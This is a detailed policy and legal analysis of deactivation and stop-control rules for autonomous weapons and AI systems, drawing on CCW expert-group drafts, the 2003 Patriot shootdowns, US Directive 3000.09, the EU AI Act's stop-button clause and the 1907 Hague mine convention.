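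There is a wide gap between the two categories. A weapon that its operator can stop only while it is within radio range is not impossible to terminate, so it isn't unacceptable. But people can't suspend it at any time, so it isn't clearly acceptable either. Many real weapons with a range longer than their data link would fall into this gap. The ban also appears to cover only weapons with all five characteristics, and very few weapons that an army would want to buy have them all. On that reading, a weapon that nobody could stop would not be banned if it never learned anything new.

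In 2023, the United States and several allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, submitted draft articles that treated deactivation as an engineering precaution. The articles listed self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms, terms also used in the rules on landmines, among the measures states could use to limit a weapon's effects. These mechanisms work without a command from the user, although American policy for its own forces also provides for operators to switch systems off. The draft articles were based on existing international humanitarian law and were not meant to add a general right of human veto.

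Some states go further and consider any special rule unnecessary. Israel argued at the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, that existing IHL is sufficient for weapons with autonomous functions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of one sitting, records Israel's argument that human judgment can take effect through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, none of which implies continuous supervision. Israel therefore wanted the group to present its list of control measures as steps states can take where appropriate. Canada likewise denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations.

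The case for relying on existing law is that Article 57 already covers the refugees in the valley, and a second rule might only create disputes about how the two relate. Pakistan gave the best answer by distinguishing care from capacity. Care is a standard of conduct that a commander can meet by acting diligently, whatever the weapon can do, while capacity is the ability to act. If the rule concerns only care, the commander without a radio link has complied as long as she thought hard before the launch. Article 57(2)(b) sets out when she must stop an attack but doesn't clearly require anyone to give her the means to do so, and a deactivation rule would add that requirement.

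### Must the user be able to stop the weapon throughout?

At that last session, Ireland proposed adding to the text that human beings retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation of the system, while making clear that this did not mean constant direct control. Singapore objected, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. It thought the proposal was impossible to carry out and at odds with the idea of autonomy.

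Finland raised the more general difficulty that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. No weapon could therefore meet a duty to keep the ability to intervene throughout the operation. The Finnish delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack after the human operator has lost the ability to do so. That is an advantage if, for instance, a munition in its final dive detects a red cross on a roof. But the software will abort only for dangers that its designers foresaw and its sensors can recognise, so it would miss cases like the refugees in old army lorries.

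Norway defended the Irish wording by reading it more narrowly. In its view, the proposal meant that a person legally required to make a judgment at some moment must be able to apply it to the system at that moment. It did not require continuous control. Norway linked this reading to the duty of constant care in Article 57, under which attackers may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change. It therefore objected to draft wording that seemed to treat a decision made before activation as sufficient in every case.

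This answers Finland's point fairly well, because the law cannot sensibly require a fresh judgment about a warhead half a second from impact. It answers Singapore's less fully. If a warship's crew activates its guns on an empty sea with missiles approaching, the law may require only one judgment, before activation, and in that case it doesn't matter that the crew can't veto each burst. Near a civilian air route, the law may well require a judgment about each radar contact, which the crew would have no time to make. Norway's principle would then prohibit using the guns in automatic mode there, a conclusion that states with air defences have reason to resist.

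Singapore's example is strongest as an objection to requiring a veto over individual shots. A crew too slow to prevent the first wrong shot may still be quick enough to take the weapon out of automatic mode before the fifth. Neither the Irish wording nor the objections to it distinguished between vetoing a shot and turning off automatic mode, although a drafter could require only the second.

Norway also wanted the text to mention a limit on the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may attack before somebody has to authorise it again. Nigeria and the ICRC supported this, while Denmark welcomed the removal of the reference from the text. Such a limit is a useful substitute for a stop command, because a munition that needs new approval after attacking two targets will stop there even if the radio fails or the operator has fallen asleep.

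### Paragraph III.7.D of the December 2025 draft

The expert group worked from a rolling text, a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, includes versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025 in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The group's 2023 report had recommended operator training and limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but did not mention deactivation.

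The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), gives deactivation its own sub-paragraph, III.7.D. Under it, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The sentence combines the ICRC's terms with those of the American-led draft articles, and most of its weaknesses come from how it joins them.

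The draft does not define "timely", and what counts as timely depends on how soon the harm would occur. The natural reference point is Article 57(2)(b), under which a deactivation would be timely if it took effect before the weapon struck a target that the attacker had learned was protected. A state could also use a looser standard, such as deactivation as soon as practicable after the order, which a weapon with a slow data link would meet. The draft gives no basis for choosing between these standards.

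The sub-paragraph also doesn't specify who or what deactivates the weapon. A human user is the obvious candidate, because paragraph 6 requires human judgement and control and paragraph 7 presents deactivation as a way to ensure them. But "can be deactivated" would also describe a weapon that only its manufacturer can switch off, or one that a supervising computer shuts down.

The biggest difficulty is "and/or", which lets a state comply with III.7.D by providing timely deactivation, an automatic mechanism, or both. A munition with no receiver and a battery that runs flat after two hours complies, because the provision lists self-deactivation. Grammatically, "timely" applies only to the first half of the sentence, so a battery that lasts 30 days would also comply. Other measures, such as the limits on duration in III.7.B, would have to prevent that.

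An automatic mechanism and a human stop also protect against different dangers. A flat battery or a self-destruct timer limits how long a weapon stays dangerous, which protects people who come across it later, but neither responds to new information. In the valley, the timer would run for another 75 minutes whether the lorries carried soldiers or refugees. A state that chose the mechanism alone would therefore have satisfied III.7.D without giving its commander any way to carry out the duty in Article 57(2)(b).

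There are still good reasons to allow automatic mechanisms. An enemy can jam a radio link, and water blocks most radio signals, so a rule that accepted only a human command would exclude many underwater weapons and would fail for others during the heaviest fighting. An enemy could also forge a stop command to switch off the weapon. China noted at the last session that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Combining this mechanism with a stop command is the most useful arrangement, because the user can stop the weapon while the link works and the weapon deactivates itself if the link is lost. To require both, the drafters would have had to write "and", with an exception for weapons that can't receive commands at all.

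The provision has modest force. Paragraph 7 begins with "should" and lists its measures only as examples ("inter alia"). Paragraph 8 requires states to take the measures into account in design, development and use, but not to adopt them. The draft also states at the start that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does.

Other provisions accompany III.7.D. Under III.7.B, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. III.7.C concerns weapons that would change the parameters of their mission without human intervention, and III.7.E would confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Paragraph 2 prohibits the use of weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A munition that may search only one empty valley for ten minutes needs a stop command much less than one that roams a province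 for a day. The ICRC similarly told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

The draft gives less guidance on what deactivation should achieve. It has no equivalent of a safe state, although a weapon that shuts down in flight could land on a town, possibly with a live warhead. Self-destruction removes the warhead but scatters fragments, and self-neutralisation makes the weapon harmless, but passers-by can't tell it from a live one. Provision III.7.D also doesn't cover a missile that the system has already released. Section IV calls for tests, including realistic simulations, that could show a state how long deactivation takes and where the weapon ends up, but it doesn't mention testing deactivation.

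The EU's stop-button clause has almost the opposite strengths. It is binding, requires the system to halt in a safe state and gives human overseers control of the stop, so a provider could not replace them with a battery that runs flat. But it doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop. Adding "timely" would not set a limit in seconds, but it would establish that a stop that comes too late for its purpose doesn't comply. An authority could then ask the provider what harm the stop was meant to prevent and how quickly that harm would occur.

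Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, rather than the deactivation rule, determines when a weapon must be stopped. The AI Act's nearest equivalent, the general aim of oversight in Article 14(2), sets a much vaguer deadline than the moment of impact. It is clear when a bomb has gone off, but a bank could dispute when a wrongly rejected applicant suffers harm.

### From the July 2026 draft to the final report

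In 2026 the chair turned the rolling text into a draft report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the last rolling text (5 June), a draft report (7 July), further suggestions from the chair (end of August), a revised draft (3 September) and the final report. The paragraph numbers changed several times between versions, so a reference to "paragraph 36" is ambiguous unless it gives the version's date.

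Paragraph 36 of the July draft contained both the requirement of human judgement and control and the measures for implementing it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep all the measures, (a) to (d), at their existing level of detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, also recommended keeping the paragraph and named the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as one of its components. The draft kept deactivation but no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as the May and December 2025 versions had. The ICRC regretted the loss of this safeguard, to which it attached great importance.

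The chair then divided the material in paragraph 36 among three paragraphs and moved deactivation to 38(d). The ICRC told the other delegations that "can" in 38(d) means users must be able to deactivate the weapon, though they need not do so. It argued that the measures were already general and set no thresholds, so making them optional as well would leave them meaningless. In its view, all the measures apply to every autonomous weapon, and only the details vary. Finland accepted the same list on the understanding that it gave examples of possible measures.

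China proposed different wording for 38(d), under which states would build appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities into these weapons as needed during development. This would move the duty from the commander to the designer, which makes sense because a munition's receiver must be installed before launch. But "as needed" would let the developing state decide that a weapon needs neither capability, and the proposal did not specify when deactivation must be possible. It was much weaker than China's 2022 position that people should be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

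On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft in which he had deleted an earlier paragraph, moving the measures to paragraph 37, and split one of the sub-paragraphs. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained the main changes and announced none to deactivation. By the following evening the numbering had changed again. In its statement for the record, Turkey treated 36(d) as the rule on mission parameters, which had come just before deactivation in the list. With the split, the deactivation measure would have become 36(e).

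| Text | Place of the deactivation measure | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | III.7.D | GGE on LAWS: timely deactivation and/or an automatic mechanism |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 | Human Rights Watch: ability to deactivate or neutralise |
| Chair's suggestions, debated at the last session | 38(d) | United Nations transcript: China proposes capabilities "as needed" |
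| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Among the measures in paragraph 37 | United Nations transcript: chair announces no change to it |
| Final report, September 2026 | Probably 36(e), if retained | Human Rights Watch: not among the reported deletions |

The group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The chair later dated the adoption to Friday 4 September in a United Nations transcript, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both can be right, because on the Friday evening the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on the same day.

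Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly weaker than the drafts and attributes this to Russia and the United States, among others. It lists the removal of references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also shrank from international law in general to IHL. The list does not include deactivation, which the organisation had named three days earlier as something worth defending, so it would probably have noticed a deletion. The chair did not mention a deletion on 3 September either, which makes it likely that some deactivation measure survived. The wording is less certain because none of these accounts quotes the adopted measure, and a short list of the main losses could easily have left out a change from "timely" to "as needed".

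Two of the reported deletions affect deactivation even if the wording on deactivation itself is intact. A stop control has to be built into a weapon before anyone uses it, so removing the references to design and development reduces the pressure on developers to include one. Removing the reference to reliability gives states less reason to show that the control works under jamming, in bad weather, or after years in storage.

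### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's mandate, reproduced in UNODA (2025), had been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with those elements. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block a decision that most members support.

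The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. Deactivation could become part of either the prohibitions or the regulations, since China's papers use it to help identify weapons that states should ban, while the rolling text includes it as a precaution for weapons they may use.

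During its two-year mandate, the expert group can also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, such as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument is still possible, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Supporters of a deactivation rule have time under the mandate to define "timely" and replace "and/or", but any state that prefers the looser wording can withhold its consent.

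## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the American rule on supervised weapons

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men on board. The crews could have stopped either engagement before launch or aborted the missiles in flight, but did neither. American policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, weighs an operator's power to stop such a weapon against the damage it could do, while the EU's stop-button clause does not.

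### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watch their screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by characteristics such as its flight path and whether it replies to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that flies like a missile and doesn't reply can therefore appear on the screen as a missile.

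The crew's next step depends on the operating mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can still abort the missile after launch. The crew can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing while the radar and computer keep working.

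Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly on a missile's path. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of the engagement. Hawley's main complaint is that operators can halt an engagement but have few ways to influence how the system conducts it.

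### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado that was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. That implies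 a speed of 960 miles an hour, unusually fast for a bomber on its way to land, so the one-minute figure may refer to the missile the crew thought they saw.

The Board of Inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting seems like an easy answer only in hindsight, because a real missile would have come closer with every second the crew spent guarding against a mistaken shot, and it could have hit them.

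The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the shot rather than merely failing to veto it. The Ministry also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means that it was working apart from its battalion, not that the machine fired by itself. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, but gives no details of the Tornado battery's settings. If the crew did approve the shot, the case counts against both human approval and supervision as safeguards, because a person in the loop agreed with the computer.

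The crew had little information to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit display did not warn the airmen.

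### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything. The batteries stayed in automatic mode so they could respond quickly once someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference in the radar produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's control post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near its target, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought down the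 aircraft as its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

Hawley doesn't say how many seconds were available, but he notes that ballistic-missile engagements are often too short for a battery to ask higher command for permission. The director could have left the launchers on standby, or ordered the batteries out of automatic mode before readying the launchers. Someone could also have aborted the missile after launch. But each of these steps required a person to doubt the track or remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the screen showed the aircraft as an incoming missile.

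An Army board later concluded that the crew had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this conclusion hindsight bias. He believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The evidence may have existed, but that does not show that a crew expecting a missile could have recognised that evidence in time.

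Standby mode came close to deactivating the launchers, since none could fire until a person turned it on again. The weakness was in the restart, because making a launcher ready had become the same act as firing it, while the director who gave the order thought of them as separate. If the batteries had returned from standby in semi-automatic mode, the order would have made the launchers ready without firing them, as the director intended. Neither the EU's stop-button clause, which requires a safe halt, nor the CCW's draft rule on deactivation addresses how a system should restart.

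### Why the veto was of little use

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

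The record also helps explain why crews believed their screens. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which were the shootdowns. An operator who always trusted the computer would have been right in the other nine, and would have needed an independent reason for doubt to catch the two errors. The computer's record on anti-radiation missiles was far worse, because the only such engagement the Defense Science Board mentions is the one that destroyed the Tornado.

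Training made Patriot crews less likely to doubt the system. The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board agreed that the crews had learned to trust the software. It considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

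Hawley doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably even then. He recalls an American general asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People lose vigilance when nothing happens for hours, and they need time to understand a situation before they can intervene sensibly. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever controls it has.

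Hawley had warned the Army about all this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has some stake in showing that the accidents were predictable. But the British and American inquiries support him on trust and training. He also reports that similar mistakes still happened in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, traces the accidents to earlier causes in flawed software development and acquisition. According to Hawley, this can happen because the military leaves most serious testing until a design is nearly finished, when it is too late to change how people and machine divide the work.

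After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a crew often has no time to ask. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

### Directive 3000.09

The American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon official called the revision "not a major policy change". The Directive governs the department's own weapons and personnel and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

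The American rule requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This stop doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault, so it can work when people are too slow. But it probably would not have saved either aircraft, because nothing in the accounts of the shootdowns suggests that the missiles exceeded a limit of time or place.

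The rule on displays and controls is more relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown. An interface must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If the tactical director had seen a warning that any ready launcher would fire immediately, he might have given a different order.

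The Directive comes closest to setting a deadline in its glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The definition gives no limit in seconds, but it does require the intervention to be complete before the damage becomes unacceptable.

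Suppose a fault makes an automatic gun destroy one friendly surveillance drone every five seconds, and the operator needs 18 seconds to notice and stop it. The unit loses three drones. If it can tolerate losing five, the gun meets the definition. If the same fault would make the gun fire on aircraft with people on board, even one hit is too many, and the gun fails the definition because the operator can't stop it in time. The gun would meet a fixed limit of, for example, 20 seconds in both situations, but the Directive's wording requires someone to consider what the gun might hit.

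That person still has to decide what "unacceptable" means. The Directive's definition of an unintended engagement helps somewhat, since it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. But the Directive sets no numerical limit, and a lenient reviewer could count the first wrong shot as acceptable because the operator can stop the second. The phrase also refers to the weapon's design, and a tired or poorly trained crew might still be unable to use the control in time, although separate provisions on training and testing should reveal some of these problems.

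### Weapons exempt from senior review

The deadline helps determine which weapons need special approval. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it before the military fields it. The Directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that are "time-critical" or come in such numbers that they could saturate the defence. These weapons must be for local defence and must target objects, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

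A weapon that operators cannot stop before unacceptable damage occurs doesn't meet the definition of operator-supervised, so it cannot use this exemption. The phrase is therefore more a condition for the exemption than a general ban. A weapon that fails the condition may still go ahead if the senior officials approve it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

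The Directive doesn't explain the exemption, but the likely reasons are that a crew facing twenty missiles cannot approve each shot, that the defender knows roughly where the attack will come from and what it will look like, and that the military has used such defences for decades. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely may prevent the system from working properly.

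The exemption covers the weapons whose operators have the least time to supervise them. Patriot would probably qualify when it protects a base from missiles, because the exemption depends on intended use and both shootdowns began as attempts to intercept supposed missiles. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review, but a separate group of senior officials does not have to ask whether the operator's veto would work.

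It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the senior review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

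The Directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. News coverage up to the beginning of December did not report a new version, though one may exist.

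Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the Directive's definitions without replacing them. Even a small edit could have a large effect, because the deadline for stopping a supervised weapon appears only in a definition. If a revision kept the exemption but deleted the words about damage, a weapon could avoid senior review even if its stop control worked too late.

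Approval of a related class of weapons, defences against drones, is already getting faster. A memorandum of 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also allows interim approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The department said the memorandum does not change the rules for using these defences in operations.

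### Disengaging a system that misbehaves

The Directive also incorporates the AI principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

NATO included a similar principle in its 2021 AI strategy. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, lists the ability to respond to unintended behavior among its safeguards against failure. Both texts give disengagement and deactivation as examples of a response, so another effective response could be enough.

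The principle helps only if somebody recognises the behaviour as unintended, which was difficult in 2003. The computer classified the Tornado by the criteria its programmers had given it, and the crew followed their rules, so the system behaved as specified even though nobody wanted the result. The false track that led to the F/A-18's loss was clearly unintended, but on the screen it looked like the kind of threat the battery was meant to stop. An operator watching for misbehaviour might not have seen any until an aircraft was missing.

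The principle is more useful between accidents. The two shootdowns were ten days apart, long enough for commanders to suspect the system and change how they used it. Standby mode was a sensible precaution and might have prevented another loss like the Tornado's if a second battery had made the same mistake. But once the launchers returned to ready, the system would still automatically engage false ballistic-missile tracks.

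Someone also has to monitor a system after the military puts it into service. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too small a sample to give a reliable rate. But without monitoring, people would discover unintended behaviour only by accident, and until then they would not know to deactivate the system.

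### Limits set in advance

If a crew has one minute and poor information, it may be better to decide beforehand where and when the weapon can fire, and at what. Setting these limits in advance adds nothing to the intervention time, and the people who set them can consult maps, intelligence and flight schedules over several weeks.

The Tornado inquiry provides good evidence for this approach. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on many types from around the world. The Board of Inquiry considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, the computer might never have classified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew would not have had to decide whether to fire. The inquiry also found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the airspace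 planners had considered the batteries' positions and range.

Patriot had a limit on target type in the 2003 war. It was assigned to engage ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. It still shot down two aircraft, because the limit relied on the computer to identify targets. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and on 2 April it tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. The limit allowed Patriot to fire in both cases, and the missile launched at the false track homed in on the F/A-18. A person with a veto can at least use other information, such as a call from headquarters or knowledge that friendly aircraft are returning.

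This is a serious objection to limits on target type but a weaker one to limits on place and time, because a battery can determine where it is aiming and how long it has been active without classifying the target. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If the battery could not fire into such a corridor without special permission, an aircraft inside it would be protected even if the screen showed it as a missile. However, an enemy missile might come through the same corridor, and pilots must be able to stay inside it.

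Limits on duration would have helped much less, because a battery defending troops has to be ready all night. A cap on the number of engagements before someone has to renew the authorisation is useful when one mistake is tolerable but many are not. It would not have saved either aircraft, because each was shot down in the same engagement in which the mistake was made.

Narrower target criteria also carry a risk, because a crew could miss a real missile of a type that the intelligence officers had not expected. In 2003 this risk was probably worth taking for anti-radiation missiles, given the British inquiry's account of the known threat from Iraq, but the broad criteria might be necessary against another enemy. The criteria should be chosen by people who can compare the threats and the friendly traffic beforehand, since a crew with one minute to act cannot make that comparison.

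Limits set in advance therefore do more than a veto to prevent the first mistaken shot, provided they use information independent of the computer's classification. A veto is still useful for events nobody foresaw, and for stopping a fault after the first shot reveals it. With a reliable second source of identification in the 2003 cases, the battery could have held its fire automatically when the sources disagreed, and the crew would have had a reason to question the screen.

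### The same minute in a civilian system

Suppose an AI safety component in a city's gas supply detects what looks like a burst pipe. It sounds an alarm, waits one minute and then closes the district's main valve unless an engineer cancels. If nobody cancels a false alarm in January, 8,000 homes would lose heating, and gas workers would need days to visit and reconnect them all. If the engineer cancels a genuine alarm, escaping gas may cause an explosion.

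The stop-button clause requires a halt in a safe state, but which state is safe depends on whether the pipe has burst. Leaving the valve open could be disastrous if it has, but if the alarm is false, closing the valve would cause the harm the engineer wanted to avoid. The provider might isolate the damaged section first, affecting perhaps 300 homes, and let the engineer decide about the rest, since making the cancel button respond faster can't solve this problem.

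Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act is relevant to the trust that the Patriot crews placed in their screens, because it requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. An independent pressure reading that could contradict the alarm would help the gas engineer much more than a warning in the manual, but the clause doesn't specifically require such a reading.

It also leaves open whether one minute is enough. On the strict reading of Article 14, the provider would have to give the engineer longer or keep the system off the market, while on the proportional reading the automatic limit of 300 homes might make up for the short time. On either reading, the American phrase about unacceptable damage would require the provider to compare the engineer's response with the harm. If trials showed that engineers needed four minutes to recognise a false alarm, the provider would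 have to show that the button worked and that the harm in those four minutes stayed acceptable, or redesign the system until it did.

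## Mines, torpedoes and loitering munitions that must stop themselves

The Patriot crews were at their controls when the missiles launched, but a minelayer's crew sails away and leaves mines that may stay dangerous for months. Since 1907, treaties have specified in advance what such weapons must do when no command can reach them. Unlike the stop-button clause and the CCW draft, these rules set limits in hours, days and failure rates. Loitering munitions often have an operator for part of their flight, but radio jamming can cut the operator off.

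### The one-hour rule of 1907

An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Article 1 of *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) bans three kinds of weapon:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour of the moment when the person who laid them loses control of them
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings
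- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target

In each case an event triggers the stop, and the weapon must respond without help. Nobody has to notice a fault, decide what to do or send a command, so the intervention time is only the time the mechanism takes to work.

The one-hour limit also restricts where a drifting mine can do harm. In a current of two knots, the mine travels two nautical miles before it becomes harmless. If it stayed live for 30 days, it could travel 1,440 nautical miles and sink a ship that had never been near the war.

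The hour begins when the person who laid the mine "ceases to control" it, and the Convention does not define control. A captain who watches his drifting mines from a mile away might claim that he still controls them, although he couldn't keep one from touching a fishing boat. A careful designer would avoid this dispute by starting the timer when the mine enters the water.

Anchored mines can stay live for as long as their cables hold, and the Convention relies on people to make them safe. Belligerents must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time and to remove them after the war. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. These duties are much looser than the one-hour rule, probably because an anchored mine stays where its owner put it and a ship that has been warned can avoid it.

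The Convention had little direct legal force. It applies only if every state fighting in a war has joined it, and states without suitable mines had to convert their stocks only "as soon as possible". According to the abstract of a later legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the Convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The Convention also does not cover influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the Convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

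### A permitted failure rate

The rules for land mines are more detailed. They are in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which belongs to the CCW. It took effect on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. It defines three ways in which a munition can stop being dangerous without a command:

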